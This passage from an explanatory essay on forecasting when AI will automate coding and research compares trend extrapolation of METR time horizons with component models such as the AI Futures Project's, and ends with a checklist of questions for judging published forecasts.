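If the typical error is 1 year for the trend forecast and 1.5 years for the component forecast, and the errors are uncorrelated, the trend forecast gets a weight of 0.69, close to the forecaster's choice. With a correlation of 0.5, its weight rises to 0.86, which would move her pooled forecast to 63 per cent. With a correlation of two thirds, it gets all the weight, because the less accurate forecast no longer adds anything. The formula is for averaging dates, so it is only a rough guide to weighting probabilities, but there too a higher correlation favours the more accurate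 forecast. If the colleague chose his numbers after looking at METR's chart, his forecast partly copies hers, and their errors would be correlated.

Shared evidence also matters when forecasts agree. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at 70 per cent. The combined probability is 84 per cent if they used entirely separate evidence, but still 70 per cent if they used the same evidence.

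The kind of work can matter more than any of this. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If this is right, AI's 50% horizon on such tasks will have passed a working month a year before the deadline. The same forecast gives horizons of only hours or days at a 90% success rate.

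In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI performance on ordinary research work is far behind METR's trend. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. A 41-fold gap is 5.4 doublings, or nearly two years at the 2023 rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not be enough. The forecaster's 55 per cent therefore applies to METR's tasks and should not be used as a forecast for a month of a researcher's ordinary work.

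### A working hybrid: the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project maintains the best-known forecast that combines both methods. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the December 2025 version, the project extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon such a system might need, then adjusted the path for factors that a trend leaves out.

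| Part of the model | Kind | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of time horizons | Trend | METR's measurements |
| Whether later doublings come faster | Shape of the trend | Theory, with little data |
| Horizon that an automated coder needs | Component | Judgement |
| Growth of computation and research staff | Component | Projections of inputs |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Component | Surveys and judgement |
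| Skill at choosing experiments ("research taste") | Component, mainly after the automated coder | Past progress on other measures, and judgement |

Changing how the components are modelled can move the forecast date by years without any new evidence about AI. When this model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, the median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and the project attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. In the comparison where the shift was five years, about two came from the new model giving AI a smaller effect on research, partly because the old model had ignored that further improvements get harder to find. The shape of the trend matters just as much. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing accelerating growth with a plain exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

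In the first update of 2026, the trend led to earlier forecasts. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After AI Futures Project switched to METR's newer suite and added new models, the two forecasters shortened their doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. Opus 4.6 was also among the new data points, so Kokotajlo may have counted its performance twice. That may still have been right if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested.

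The next update, in mid-2026, changed the medians only slightly but added two other ways to locate the automated coder. AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

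Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The present uplift is uncertain, though. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and even the upper figure would lengthen the wait to 33 months. METR considers these figures too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

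More recent self-reports are higher still. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Putting that figure into the formula leaves four months. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before, so either the employees overestimate the help they get or something other than their work limits progress. A forecaster should correct such a figure before using it in the formula.

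The other addition is revenue. The AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the leading developer's revenue to its ECI score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The project then guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Readers who commented on the project's update called this the weakest of the three methods. A company can sell more AI without making it more capable, and competition can hold revenue down while capability rises.

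All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But he chose the settings for all three, and they all use the same model of research progress to produce a date. The project says that existing views may have influenced the choices, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift settings. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

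The same caution applies to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its author, Thomas Kwa, uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33 and leaves out time horizons. He forecasts from computation, algorithmic efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do. His early-2030s date is not fully independent of other forecasts, because he describes his settings as educated guesses drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. He also doubts that anyone can back-test the model, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

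Each of the project's forecasters applies their own judgement to the model's output. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought its 70 per cent probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were no closer than before, even though both had access to the same model, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so predicting the actual date requires adding the chance of pauses and regulation.

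### When breaking up a question helps

Psychologists have studied the same choice with questions that have known answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong gave 280 people ten quantities to estimate, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Working from parts improved accuracy for extreme quantities that people were very unsure of, but often made estimates of other quantities worse.

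Splitting a forecast into parts can reduce the error when a direct guess would be far off, but can increase it when the direct guess is already fairly accurate. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and a forecaster replaces it with the product of four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4, or four. But if the direct guess were typically wrong by only a factor of two, using four estimates each wrong by a factor of 1.5 would be slightly worse, because their product would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.5^√4, or 2.25.

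By this reasoning, components are unlikely to improve the central estimate of when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, because a series of measurements already extends most of the way to that point. They should help more in estimating when AI can do nearly all valuable work, because no series measures that and a direct guess could easily be wrong by decades.

People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people how often various causes would explain a car that won't start. Those who saw the full list put 8 per cent of cases under "all other problems". Others saw a list without three of the named causes and should have put about 47 per cent in that category, but they put only 14. Experienced mechanics also put too little there. A component-level forecaster should therefore allow more for unlisted items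 than feels natural, including both unknown solutions and unknown obstacles.

A forecast from the overall record can also give a later date than one from the parts. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team that was writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years, when they finished at all. The team took eight years. This is one anecdote, but it fits the advice to start from the overall record and use the parts to adjust the forecast.

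### Questions for a published forecast

The first thing to check is how the event is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A headline could use either date as the year when AI overtakes people. The second is whether outsiders can examine the evidence. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take more of the conclusions on trust, though the redactions don't make those conclusions wrong.

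| Question | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| What exactly has to happen, and who will decide whether it has? | Comparing dates for different events |
| Which tasks and what success rate does the measure use? | Treating a test result as a forecast for ordinary work |
| Why does the trend start in that year? | Presenting a choice of window as a measured rate |
| Does the range allow for a wrong starting value and a break in the trend? | Mistaking the scatter of past data for the full uncertainty |
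| Which setting moves the date most, and what supports it? | Trusting a detailed simulation that depends on one guess |
| Must all the listed components succeed, or is one enough? | Multiplying or adding numbers that don't combine that way |
| How much room does the list leave for missing items? | Assuming that the list is complete |
| Do methods that agree share data or authors? | Counting the same evidence twice |
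| Does the forecast assume that nobody slows development? | Reading a conditional date as a prediction |
| Did new data or a new model change the date since the last version? | Mistaking a revised assumption for news about AI |
| What result in the next year would count against it? | Accepting a forecast that nobody can check until it is too late to use |
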